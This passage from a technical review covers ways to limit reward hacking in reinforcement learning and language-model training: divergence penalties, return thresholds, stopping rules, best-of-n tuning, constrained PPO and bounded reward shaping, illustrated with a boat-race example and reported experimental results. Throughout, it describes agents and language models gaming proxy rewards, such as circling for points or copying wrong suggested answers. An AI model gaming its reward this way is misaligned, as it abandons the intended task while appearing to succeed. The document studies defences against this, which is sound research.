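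These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't select it this way. The theory suggests a strength of σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, but r also depends on the true reward and has to be estimated. In traffic and glucose control, the χ² penalty improved on the reference policy by about 85 percent as much as training on the true reward did, but in the pandemic simulator it improved by 11 percent as much.

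### When the reference policy blocks improvement

A penalty on distance from the reference policy discourages every large change, including good ones. In the boat example, the penalised score is the mean return minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Always racing then scores 9.5 − 0.69λ, always circling scores 29.7 − 4.61λ, and keeping the reference policy scores 5.05. Racing scores highest only if λ is between about 5.2 and 6.4. With a weaker penalty, circling scores highest, and with a stronger one, keeping the reference policy does.

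Now suppose the reference policy idles much more often, racing in 5 percent of episodes, circling in 1 percent and idling in 94 percent. Racing is now also a big change from the reference policy, and scores 9.5 − 3.00λ. It beats circling only if λ is above 12.6, and beats the reference policy only if λ is below 2.9, so no penalty strength makes racing the best of the three. Capping points at 10 solves the problem. Racing is then best for any λ between about 0.25 and 3, because the penalty only has to cancel circling's lead of 0.4 points.

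Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for such a range of λ in four small grid worlds. In each, they compared a safe policy that had stopped learning, a policy trained on the hackable reward and a policy trained on the true reward. They checked whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward first, using both KL divergence and the square root of χ² on occupancy. In a world with rocks and diamonds, no strength worked in any of ten runs. In the other three worlds, the share of runs in which some strength worked depended on the divergence and on how they turned learned values into policies. It was 0 to 60 percent in a box-moving world, 0 to 30 percent in a tomato-watering world, and 40 to 100 percent in a world with a supervisor who is sometimes absent.

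They didn't train agents with the penalty, and a penalised agent might learn a policy somewhere between the three. This may partly explain why Laidlaw and colleagues got good results on the tomato task, though the two tests also used different versions of the task and different reference policies. The comparison still shows that a penalty strong enough to stop hacking can also make the best honest policy score worse than no improvement at all.

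Opryshko and colleagues propose judging each new experience by how learning from it would change the agent's behaviour. When the agent receives a surprising reward, their method copies the agent and trains one copy with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower. In the box-moving world, the agent first learns to push a box upwards. It later finds a tile that gives 5 points, but exploiting the tile repeatedly moves the box down. The current estimates don't include the 5 points, so the copy that exploits the tile scores worse and the agent never learns to exploit it.

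If the estimates are within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can make the agent's forecast policy worse by at most 2ε. In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

The method needs no reference policy, but it needs initial data without any hacking, so that the agent's first estimates reflect the intended task. In the grid worlds, the researchers collected this data in versions from which they had removed the opportunity to hack. In the tomato world, they also had to give the agent a model of the environment that stayed accurate even when a bucket made everything look watered. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss the hack in the CoastRunners boat race. If the agent has already learned that hitting targets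 is valuable, circling to hit more of them agrees with its current estimates, and the check would allow it.

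## Setting the threshold

In the boat examples, the designer knew that a finished race was worth 10 points and could set the threshold at 10. For most tasks, nobody knows in advance what proxy return corresponds to good work or at what return hacking begins. A designer can base the threshold on a demonstrator's return, stop training according to a rule, calibrate the threshold against a measure of quality, or try several thresholds and check the results. Each approach needs different information and fails differently when that information is wrong.

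### Levels taken from demonstrations

The simplest threshold is the average return of a competent person or an existing controller. If the agent can see and do the same things as this demonstrator, requiring it to match that return on average is feasible, because the demonstrator's own policy does so. The same threshold may be too high if it applies to every episode, because a demonstrator whose returns vary symmetrically around their average falls short of it in half of all episodes.

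A hack may also be able to reach a score that people have demonstrated. OpenAI's boat-racing agent outscored human players by circling, so a threshold at the human average would have accepted its policy. Designers can also use what demonstrations show about how people earned their scores. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) limits how far the agent's occupancy measure can move from the expert's. It aims for a policy that earns at least the expert's return and is nearly as feasible. The limit also makes the expert a reference policy, which can block large improvements.

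The level can also be set from the agent's own results. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) trains an agent to copy its good episodes. In one test, an episode counted as good if its return was at least two standard deviations above the average of the collected episodes. With an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, that means a return of at least 70. This helped when good episodes were hard to produce, but a fixed level did better when the agent could reach the highest one. A moving level is also a weakness when the proxy is faulty, because once the agent starts hacking, its average return rises and soon only hacked episodes count as good.

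A threshold that suits one task may not suit another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same cost limit of 20 to a set of simulated robot tasks. In two of them, Push and Button, returns fell to near zero for every method, so they could no longer be used to compare the methods. Designers can avoid this problem when the quantity they are setting a threshold for has an obvious meaning, such as the share of time a character may stand in lava, but a proxy return rarely has one.

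### Stopping before the worst case

Karwowski and colleagues turn their account of the training path into a stopping rule. The designer doesn't need to know the true reward, only an upper bound θ on the angle between it and the proxy. Training stops at the first step, from policy πᵢ to πᵢ₊₁, for which

(J_proxy(πᵢ₊₁) − J_proxy(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ × ‖R‖

and the designer keeps πᵢ. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance between the two occupancy measures. ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector, leaving out any part that no change of policy can affect. It is also the fastest rate at which the proxy return can rise.

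Dividing both sides by ‖R‖ turns the left side into the cosine of φ, the angle between the step and the proxy's direction. The rule is then to stop when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. A step raises the return of every reward whose direction is less than 90 degrees from its own. Since the true reward is within θ of the proxy, it is at most φ + θ from the step. The step therefore raises the return under every possible true reward while φ + θ is below 90 degrees, but lowers it under at least one of them once the sum exceeds 90 degrees.

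The rate of proxy gain never increases along such a path, so every later step would fail the test too. The stopping point therefore has the best worst-case return on the path. If a learning algorithm takes a less regular path, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents a drop.

In the boat example with three choices per lap, the proxy return first rises by 9.1 per unit of distance, the fastest possible rate, and then by 1.4 once the boat has stopped idling. The two rewards are 58 degrees apart, so with the correct θ, training continues only while the rate is at least 0.85 × 9.1, or 7.7. It therefore stops when the rate falls to 1.4, where the true return is at its peak of 5.6. A bound of 20 degrees is too small but gives the same result. With a bound of 8 degrees, the required rate is only 1.3, so training continues until the boat circles on every lap and its true return has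 dropped to 2. If θ is smaller than the real angle, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the simulated worlds where they had measured how often true return drops. The rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss is large because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. In most of these worlds, true return would also not have dropped without the rule. The losses were smaller when θ was small. The rule therefore suits tasks in which a drop would be much worse than a mediocre result.

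A designer might estimate θ from the amount of data used to learn the reward, or from a few expert judgements. The rule also needs occupancy measures. In large environments, estimating these takes a lot of computation and the estimates are noisy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the angle with the correlation r that Laidlaw and colleagues use. They don't look for a stopping point on a path, but train the agent against the worst reward that has this correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. If gains are in standard deviations, and the agent stays within what the reference policy sometimes does, the true gain is at least

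r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² divergence of 2, this guarantees an improvement of 0.2 if r is 0.8, but the same policy could lose 0.37 if r is 0.5. In five environments, this training gave better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, but the designer still has to supply r.

### Finding the turning point with a quality signal

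Both of these methods are cautious because they never measure quality. A designer who has some measurements of quality can look for the peak directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) does this for methods that sample several answers and select one by its proxy score. Besides best-of-n, it studies soft best-of-n, which picks each answer with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), and best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random.

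Selecting the highest score leads to what economists call the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the more answers a system compares, the more likely the top score is to be an overestimate. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, at either a peak or a low point.

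Because there is at most one turning point, finding it comes down to solving an equation. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Convert each proxy score to its percentile u among the sampled answers, from 0 to 1, and note the true reward r(u) at that percentile.
2. Write the average true reward of the selected answer as a function of n. The best of n answers has a percentile with density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the average is ∫ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.
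3. Set the derivative with respect to n to zero, which gives

∫ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

4. Solve this numerically and round n to a whole number.

For soft best-of-n, true reward and score percentile have zero covariance among the selected answers at the best λ, meaning that a higher score no longer tends to go with a better answer. This condition can also hold at a minimum, so a designer also has to check that quality rises before the solution and falls after it.

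*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* contains a small example that shows such a peak. A model has five possible answers. Three common ones make up 96 percent of its output and have proxy scores close to their true values, the best of them with a true value of 0.9. The other two, with probabilities of 3.5 and 0.5 percent, get the highest proxy scores, 0.92 and 1, but are worth only 0.4 and 0.1. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

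| Answers sampled (n) | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | **0.68** |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 128 | **0.96** | 0.26 |

Solving for the turning point gives n = 8, where the average proxy score is 0.78. This score is the proxy point, and a designer could also use it as a cap in training.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested their method on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. When the two diverged for only the top 5 percent of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onward.

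In a more realistic test, a reward model trained on human preferences served as the true reward. The proxies were small models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by that model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each of 800 prompts had 12,600 answers. When quality rose and then fell, tuning any of the three methods reduced the decline. Not selecting at all worked best when selecting by the proxy lowered quality from the start.

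The true scores can come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to run on every answer, but that judge is also a proxy. A designer also needs many true scores near the top of the range. When n is 100, the selected answer comes from the top 1 percent about 63 percent of the time, but a calibration sample of 200 answers contains only about two answers from that top 1 percent.

### Flat scores and falling quality

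A designer who has no true scores and stops when the proxy levels off may stop too late. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that quality does not necessarily level off with the proxy and may start to fall earlier. In the five-answer example, suppose the designer keeps doubling n until a doubling adds less than 0.03 to the proxy score. This happens between 64 and 128 samples, when true reward has already fallen to about half its peak. The proxy rises slowly at that stage because overrated answers are replacing good ones that scored nearly as high.

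Karwowski and colleagues' rule also responds to a slowdown, but its limit comes from θ, which is information about the true reward.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, compared stopping rules in a simulated computing cluster. Most of its jobs trained language models against reward models. In 60 percent of these runs, quality peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then declined, while in the rest it kept improving. The rules stopped the following shares:

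| Rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop halfway through | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop after two successive falls in a separate evaluation | 99.3% | 1.5% |

Waiting for one fall stopped more runs but risked reacting to noise, while waiting for four almost never stopped a run. Checking after every 5 percent of training saved 24 percent of the planned computation, compared with less than 1 percent when checking after every 30 percent.

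Zhang and colleagues designed these training curves. They made the training loss level off at about the same stage in both kinds of run, so a rule based on the loss could hardly distinguish them. The separate evaluation tracked real quality with some random noise. The percentages therefore depend on these assumptions and don't predict how the rules would perform in real training.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, this worked better than a KL penalty with the same reward model.

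Sometimes no stopping point works well. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) trained a small language model to do arithmetic with a proxy that rewarded copying a suggested answer, although the suggestion was right only 30 percent of the time. The proxy score rose to 0.96 while accuracy fell from a peak of 0.82 to 0.32. In two of three runs the untrained model was the best version, so no stopping rule could have improved on it.

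Wang then used a few verified answers to correct the reward. With a share ρ of answers checked at random, the reward for a checked answer became

proxy + (true − proxy)/ρ

while unchecked answers kept their proxy reward. On average this equals the true reward, however wrong the proxy is. Checking 5 percent of answers raised accuracy to 0.97, and to 0.98 with a refined version, the same as checking every answer. Simply replacing the proxy with the true reward for the checked 5 percent left accuracy at 0.32. If a designer can afford checks during training, correcting the reward may achieve more than finding a threshold for the faulty one.

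### Auditing several thresholds

A more direct approach is to train a policy for each of several thresholds and see what each one does. Vamplew and colleagues suggest learning all the policies in parallel, with one network that takes the threshold as an extra input. Experience gathered under one threshold also improves the policies for the others. A person can inspect the results, choose a threshold, and change it later without retraining.

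Take the boat with a reference policy that races in 50 percent of episodes, circles in 1 percent and idles in the rest. For each floor on mean return, choose the policy with the least KL divergence from the reference:

| Floor | Race | Circle | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.3% | 3.9% | 34.7% |
| 9 | **65.3%** | 9.4% | 25.3% |
| 12 | 63.0% | 20.2% | 16.7% |
| 15 | 56.2% | 32.5% | 11.3% |
| 20 | 40.1% | 54.5% | 5.4% |

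If only racing counts, 9 is the best of these floors. But an auditor who counts races in 100 episodes of each policy would measure each racing rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The floor of 12 would then look better than the floor of 9 more than a third of the time. Reducing this risk to 5 percent would take over 2,000 episodes per policy. The difference in circling is much easier to see, because the boat circles about twice as often at 12 as at 9. An audit that records what the agent did can therefore be more useful than one that only scores the result.

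The winner's curse affects audits too, since the policy with the best audit is likely to have been lucky. If ten policies are equally good and each audit has a standard error of 5 points, the best-looking one will appear nearly 8 points better than it is, on average. The designer needs a fresh audit of the chosen policy to find out how good it is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* similarly advises keeping a final set of test cases untouched once the monitoring data has influenced development. New cases won't correct for a biased judge, which will make the same mistakes on them.

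Even a small audit is better than choosing by proxy score alone. Wang tested ways to choose among nine saved versions of each arithmetic model. Choosing by proxy score alone gave a version that fell short of the best by 0.129 on average. Spreading 64 verified answers evenly over the versions reduced the shortfall to 0.028, and concentrating the checks on the leading candidates reduced it to 0.032.

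Detecting rare hacks requires larger audits. If an agent hacks in 2 percent of episodes, an audit of 50 episodes has a 36 percent chance of including no hacks, and an audit needs about 150 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

### Too low and too high

A constraint's threshold matters only within a certain range. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) measured this range for an algorithm that chooses among controllers while limiting their average overshoot. Always choosing the most conservative controller gave an overshoot of 0.44 centimetres, so no stricter limit was feasible. The overshoot was about 2 centimetres when the algorithm ignored the limit, so any limit above that had no effect. Tightening the limit from 2 to 0.5 centimetres raised the lowest achievable loss from 0.116 to 0.292.

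Setting a threshold on proxy return too low causes different problems from setting it too high. A low threshold sacrifices performance, and the agent may meet it by stalling or doing the task badly. A high threshold leaves fewer acceptable policies, and those that remain are more likely to be hacks. If only the best option passes, satisficing is the same as optimising, as Shinriki and colleagues point out. If the threshold is higher still, no policy passes, and the impossible target may itself lead the agent to cheat.

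A designer who is unsure where hacking begins can weigh the two errors. Suppose each point of threshold below that level costs a in lost performance, and each point above it costs b in damage. The expected loss is lowest at the threshold that has a probability of

a/(a + b)

of being too high. If damage is nine times as costly as lost performance, the designer should accept a 10 percent chance of setting the threshold too high. When hacking does great harm as soon as it starts, the threshold should be lower still.

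A designer can't get this probability from proxy scores, however many they collect. Wang proves this with two worlds that look identical to a learner that never verifies an outcome, although what succeeds in one fails in the other. A policy's success rates in the two worlds add up to at most 100 percent. If the best policy for each world succeeds 90 percent of the time, then in at least one world there is at least an even chance that the learner's policy falls 40 or more percentage points short of that rate.

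The proof doesn't apply if the designer already knows enough to rule out one of the worlds. A bound on θ, a set of true scores and an audit all provide this knowledge. A demonstrated score provides less, because it shows that honest behaviour can reach the threshold but doesn't show that a hack can't.

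## Capped and constrained rewards in language model training

Several research groups have built thresholds into the training of language models. The proxy is usually a reward model, and the true objective is how people would judge the answers if they could read them all.

### From preferences to a reward

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score R and predicts

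P(people prefer y to y′) = σ(R(y) − R(y′))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If an answer leads by 1 point, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73 percent of the time. With a lead of 2 points, the figure is 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices.

The language model then writes answers to many prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues give the usual objective, which includes a penalty for KL divergence from the initial model π₀:

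maximise E[R] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

They attribute the proxy's weakness to the way it reduces many different human values to one number. Features that often accompanied approval, such as an authoritative tone, can then raise the score on their own.

The reward model's preference predictions depend only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change these predictions, so a score of 3 can belong to a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another. This makes a single threshold on the raw score hard to interpret.

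### Proxy points for a dialogue model

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to stop overoptimisation with thresholds in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. They used two rewards, neither of which came from human preferences. The first, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched what the human speaker had said, counting synonyms as matches. The second, intent, was 1 if a classifier judged that the line had the same purpose as the human's, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

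The ground truth was also computed automatically, by averaging three measures of overlap with the human line and three measures of diversity and length. Moskovitz and colleagues chose this combination because it fell when the model overoptimised either reward, and they did not intend it to represent human judgement. The study therefore tests whether thresholds help when quality starts to fall beyond some level of reward, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens.

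To find the peaks, they trained the model five times on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. The ground truth rose and then fell in both cases, and they called the reward value at its peak the "proxy point". Because the two rewards are correlated, the best level of one may depend on the other. They therefore pooled the data from all ten runs, fitted a surface that predicts the ground truth from both rewards, and took its highest point, ignoring regions with little data. This gave targets of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. The combination differed from the two separate peaks, and no single run had produced it.

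They then compared four ways to use the targets, all based on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy:

| Name | Objective | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance from the targets | None |
| μ-PPO | Minimise KL divergence from the pretrained model | At least its target |
| All-PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the rewards | At most its target |
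| ξ-PPO | Minimise KL divergence from the pretrained model | Equal to its target |

The last three methods enforce their conditions with Lagrange multipliers. In ξ-PPO the multipliers can become negative, so training pushes a reward down when it is above its target.

The two objectives that minimise KL divergence achieved the best ground-truth scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. They have the same form as the robot controllers that minimised effort subject to a minimum speed. If the model stayed as it was, it would miss the reward targets. Once it meets them, it can improve on the objective only by moving back towards the pretrained model. Under μ-PPO, the intent reward still drifted above its target, which may explain its slightly lower score.

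All-PPO kept both rewards below their targets, but its objective still favoured raising them, and training was unstable. The multipliers and rewards swung widely in one run, and averaging over several runs can hide such swings. PPO-SAT needs fixed weights for the two rewards, and Moskovitz and colleagues gave it and ordinary PPO the best weights from ten trial runs each. If PPO-SAT's squared penalty applies to each line separately, a line that matches the intent receives a penalty of (1 − 0.48)², or 0.27, while one that doesn't receives 0.48², or 0.23, so on this reward alone the model would do best by never matching the intent.

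When Moskovitz and colleagues tripled the number of training steps, ξ-PPO's adjustable weights also kept it more stable than ordinary PPO, whose fixed weights suited the original training time.

The targets had to be fairly accurate. With targets 10 percent lower, the model improved faster at first, because it reached them sooner and could start reducing its KL divergence, but it levelled off at a lower score. With targets 10 percent higher, training did too little to limit the KL divergence and pushed the rewards past their useful range, which also lowered the score. For the intent reward, a 10 percent change is only about 0.05. Targets taken from the joint surface also gave better results than targets taken from the two separate peaks.

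Finding the targets took ten training runs before the final one. To save computation, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for targets within a single run, using the Nelder–Mead method, which looks for a maximum without calculating slopes:

1. Start with three pairs of targets close to the pretrained model's own scores.
2. Train with ξ-PPO until the model reaches a pair, then measure the ground truth.
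3. Drop the worst pair, try a new one on the opposite side of the other two, and repeat.

This run took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. Its final score was also strong. In one example, however, the search settled on a local peak instead of the highest one. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of reachable targets was small, so one of the starting pairs may already have been good. Like the slower method, the search needs access to the ground truth.

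### A steady score with changing quality

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ξ-PPO on a larger model, Alpaca-7B, with a single reward learned from preferences. The proxy reward models had between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters. As in Gao and colleagues' study, a larger reward model, here with 8 billion parameters, replaced human judges. To set the target, Dai and colleagues ran ordinary PPO several times, recorded the proxy reward at which the larger reward model's score peaked, and chose the most cautious of these values.

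The constraint held the proxy reward near the target, but the larger model's score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not show when overoptimisation begins. The multipliers also made training unstable.

In theory, ξ-PPO shouldn't drift like this. Among all policies with a given average reward, only one has the lowest KL divergence from the initial model, and quality would stop changing if training reached it. In practice, training only approximates that policy, and policies with the same average proxy reward can differ greatly in quality.

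Dai and colleagues blame overoptimisation mainly on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their method estimates how likely each token, a word or part of a word, would be in that data. If the probability is below about 1 in 10,000, training treats the token as having the lowest possible value. This is also a threshold, but on how unusual the text is rather than how well it scores. The reward models agreed with the larger model 76 percent of the time when both answers in a pair contained only familiar tokens, but only 58 percent of the time when the answers contained unfamiliar ones. With this method, the larger model's score kept rising with the proxy reward and ended higher than with any baseline, including ξ-PPO.

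The comparison is a limited test of ξ-PPO because Moskovitz and colleagues designed the method for several rewards. Dai and colleagues also changed how it limits the multipliers, since the original version adapted too slowly in their shorter training, and they were comparing it with their own method.

### Rewards that level off

A designer can also change the shape of the reward instead of adding a constraint. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that has an upper limit and that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their version, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each answer with a reference answer from the initial model:

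reward = σ(R(y) − R(y_ref))

According to the reward model, this is the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. Any constant that the reward model adds to all answers to a prompt cancels out. As the lead over the reference grows, each further point adds less:

| Lead over the reference | Reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
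| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Unlike a hard cap, PAR only weakens the incentive to score higher, but it keeps the order of all answers.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. They first tried hard caps, such as min(R, 5), and stronger KL penalties. Both lowered the proxy reward but raised the share of answers that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, preferred to those of the initial model. They then compared PAR with the unshaped reward and seven other methods. The table shows some of the results on two sets of test questions, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rates are against the initial model and correct for answer length:

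| Training reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Score on MT-Bench (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | **70.8%** | **5.06** |

Training on the unshaped reward ruined the model. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it strung together technical and cosmic-sounding words that made no sense. Clipping the reward to a band around its running mean was no better, probably because the mean rises with the scores and raises the upper limit. Rescaling the reward by its minimum and maximum worked for one pass through the data, but quality declined during a second pass, while it remained high with PAR.

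The reward model becomes unreliable before PAR's reward reaches its limit of 1. Fu and colleagues found that the model's predicted preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8 and became less accurate above that. An answer reaches 0.8 when it leads the reference answer by about 1.4 points, where PAR's curve still has 64 percent of its initial slope. Of the 0.5 that a model can gain over the reference answer, 0.2 therefore lies in the unreliable range.

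PAR may also help for a reason unrelated to errors in the reward. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. Fu and colleagues tested this on a second dataset by comparing PPO with GRPO, which has no critic and compares several answers to the same prompt. With PPO, Gemma 2 9B's win rate fell to zero under the unshaped reward, while training with PAR remained stable. With GRPO, PAR made less difference. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 68 percent to about 52 percent with the unshaped reward and to about 62 percent with PAR. Qwen3 4B did slightly better without PAR, at 84 percent compared with 81.

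These results support Fu and colleagues' view that much of the benefit comes from a more stable critic. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which can magnify the small differences that remain when rewards level off.

PAR did little to improve the best version that training produced. Its main advantage was keeping quality high for longer, so the exact stopping time mattered less. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the reward levels off, which worked in their experiments, but the same rule would have stopped training too late in the earlier example with five possible answers.

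### Why the best bounded reward is a step

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, asked which reward between 0 and a limit B gives users the highest average utility. They assume that the language model responds to a reward r by adopting the best policy under the KL penalty:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the formula that gave the boat policies with the least KL divergence, with 1/β in place of β. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user with a political question values a left-leaning answer at 1 and a neutral answer at 2. The initial model gives the left-leaning answer 90 percent of the time, and β is 1:

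| Reward for left-leaning and neutral answers | Left-leaning | Neutral | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 90% | 10% | 1.10 |
| 1 and 2, the user's own values | 77% | 23% | 1.23 |
| 0 and 3 | 31% | 69% | **1.69** |

Exaggerating the user's preference raises the average utility because it counteracts the initial model's bias, and it also raises the KL divergence from 0.07 to 1.0. With only two answers, dividing β by three would have the same effect.

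The general result follows from a short calculation. Let u(y) be the utility of answer y and U the average utility under the current policy. If the reward for y rises slightly, U changes at the rate

π(y) × (u(y) − U) / β

This is positive for every answer better than the current average and negative for every worse one. The best reward is therefore B for all answers with utility above a threshold m and 0 for all answers below it. The threshold must equal the average utility that the reward itself produces:

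m = U

In the example, B is 3 and m is 1.69. The neutral answer is worth 2, which is above the threshold, so it gets 3. The left-leaning answer is worth 1, so it gets 0.

The threshold depends on the policy, which depends on the threshold, but Wang and colleagues show that a designer can find it without training. Define

F(m) = E₀[w(y) × (u(y) − m)]

where E₀ is the average over the initial model's answers, and the weight w(y) is exp(B/β) if u(y) is at least m and 1 otherwise. F always falls as m rises, and it is zero at the right threshold. The designer can find this point by bisection, which means testing the middle of a range and keeping the half that contains the solution. In the example, the threshold lies between 1 and 2:

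| Threshold tested | F | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1.75 | −0.17 | 1.5 to 1.75 |
| 1.625 | 0.19 | 1.625 to 1.75 |
| 1.6875 | 0.01 | 1.6875 to 1.75 |

In practice, the designer estimates F from a sample of answers, typically ten in the experiments, and finds a separate threshold for each prompt. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt therefore moves its threshold by the same amount and has no other effect.

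With more than two answers, several may be above the threshold. In an example with five answers, Wang and colleagues' method gives an average utility of 1.39. Rewarding only the best answer gives 1.06, because the initial model almost never produces that answer.

A hard step works like a pass-or-fail reward, and a small error near the threshold can change the result completely. Wang and colleagues therefore use a smooth version in most experiments:

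reward = B × σ(α × (u(y) − m))

A larger α makes the step sharper. Sharper steps kept improving results when B was small, but eventually made them worse when B was large.

### Caps and steps compared

A cap, min(u, B), keeps differences between utilities below B and removes differences between those above it. A step increases the difference between answers on opposite sides of the threshold to B. In the political example, a cap of 3 changes nothing because both answers have utilities below 3, so the average utility stays at 1.23. A cap of 1 makes the two rewards equal, so the model behaves as it did initially.

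Wang and colleagues tested both designs on methods that steer a trained model during generation by scoring possible next tokens, and left tests during training to future work. To test the cap, they steered Qwen3-8B with increasing weight on the reward. Without a cap, the scores kept rising at high weights, but GPT-4 judged the answers at least as good as the unsteered model's less than 40 percent of the time. Caps of 5 and 2 lowered the scores but improved GPT-4's judgments. With a cap of 2, they found no reward hacking even at higher weights.

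They then compared average scores on a set of questions from the online forum Reddit. ARGS scores possible next tokens directly with the reward model, while controlled decoding uses a network trained to predict the final score. The unsteered model averaged 2.95:

| Reward | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Plain cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Smooth step at the sample's average score | 3.30 | 3.18 |
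| Smooth step at the self-consistent threshold | **3.40** | **3.37** |

Wang and colleagues attribute the cap's weaker results to its failure to distinguish the best answers from merely acceptable ones. But a hard step also rewards all answers above its threshold equally, so the advantage must come partly from the smooth curve and from adjusting the threshold to each prompt.

The scores in this table come from the same reward model that steered the answers, so they show which method raises the proxy most. A cap is designed to limit that increase. GPT-4 rated the smooth step as good as or better than the unshaped reward in about 67 percent of comparisons, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison between the step and the plain cap. In three tests judged by a different reward model, the smooth step scored higher than the unshaped reward, though by only 0.06 in one of them.

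### Only the limit protects against errors

The theorem assumes that the learned reward is the user's true utility. If the reward model overrates a bad answer, the step gives that answer the full reward B, just as it would an excellent one. The threshold does not protect against such errors, so any protection has to come from B.

This protection resembles the quantilizer's, because if the model follows the formula for π exactly, no answer can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as it was initially. With β = 1, that factor is about 20 for B = 3 and about 22,000 for B = 10. The guarantee is weaker when the method steers each token separately. For answers of up to T tokens, Wang and colleagues prove only that the KL divergence is at most TB/β. With B = 10, β = 1 and 128 tokens, this bound is 1,280, which is too loose to rule out much.

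The boat example shows how much can depend on B. Take the earlier reference policy, which circles in 1 percent of episodes, as the initial policy, and suppose the designer treats the boat's average scores as true utilities. With β = 1, the best step reward leads to these policies:

| Limit B | Threshold | Race | Circle | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 72% | 1% | 26% |
| 3 | 9.4 | **94%** | 2% | 5% |
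| 4 | 13.7 | 33% | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 19.7 | 20% | **60%** | 20% |

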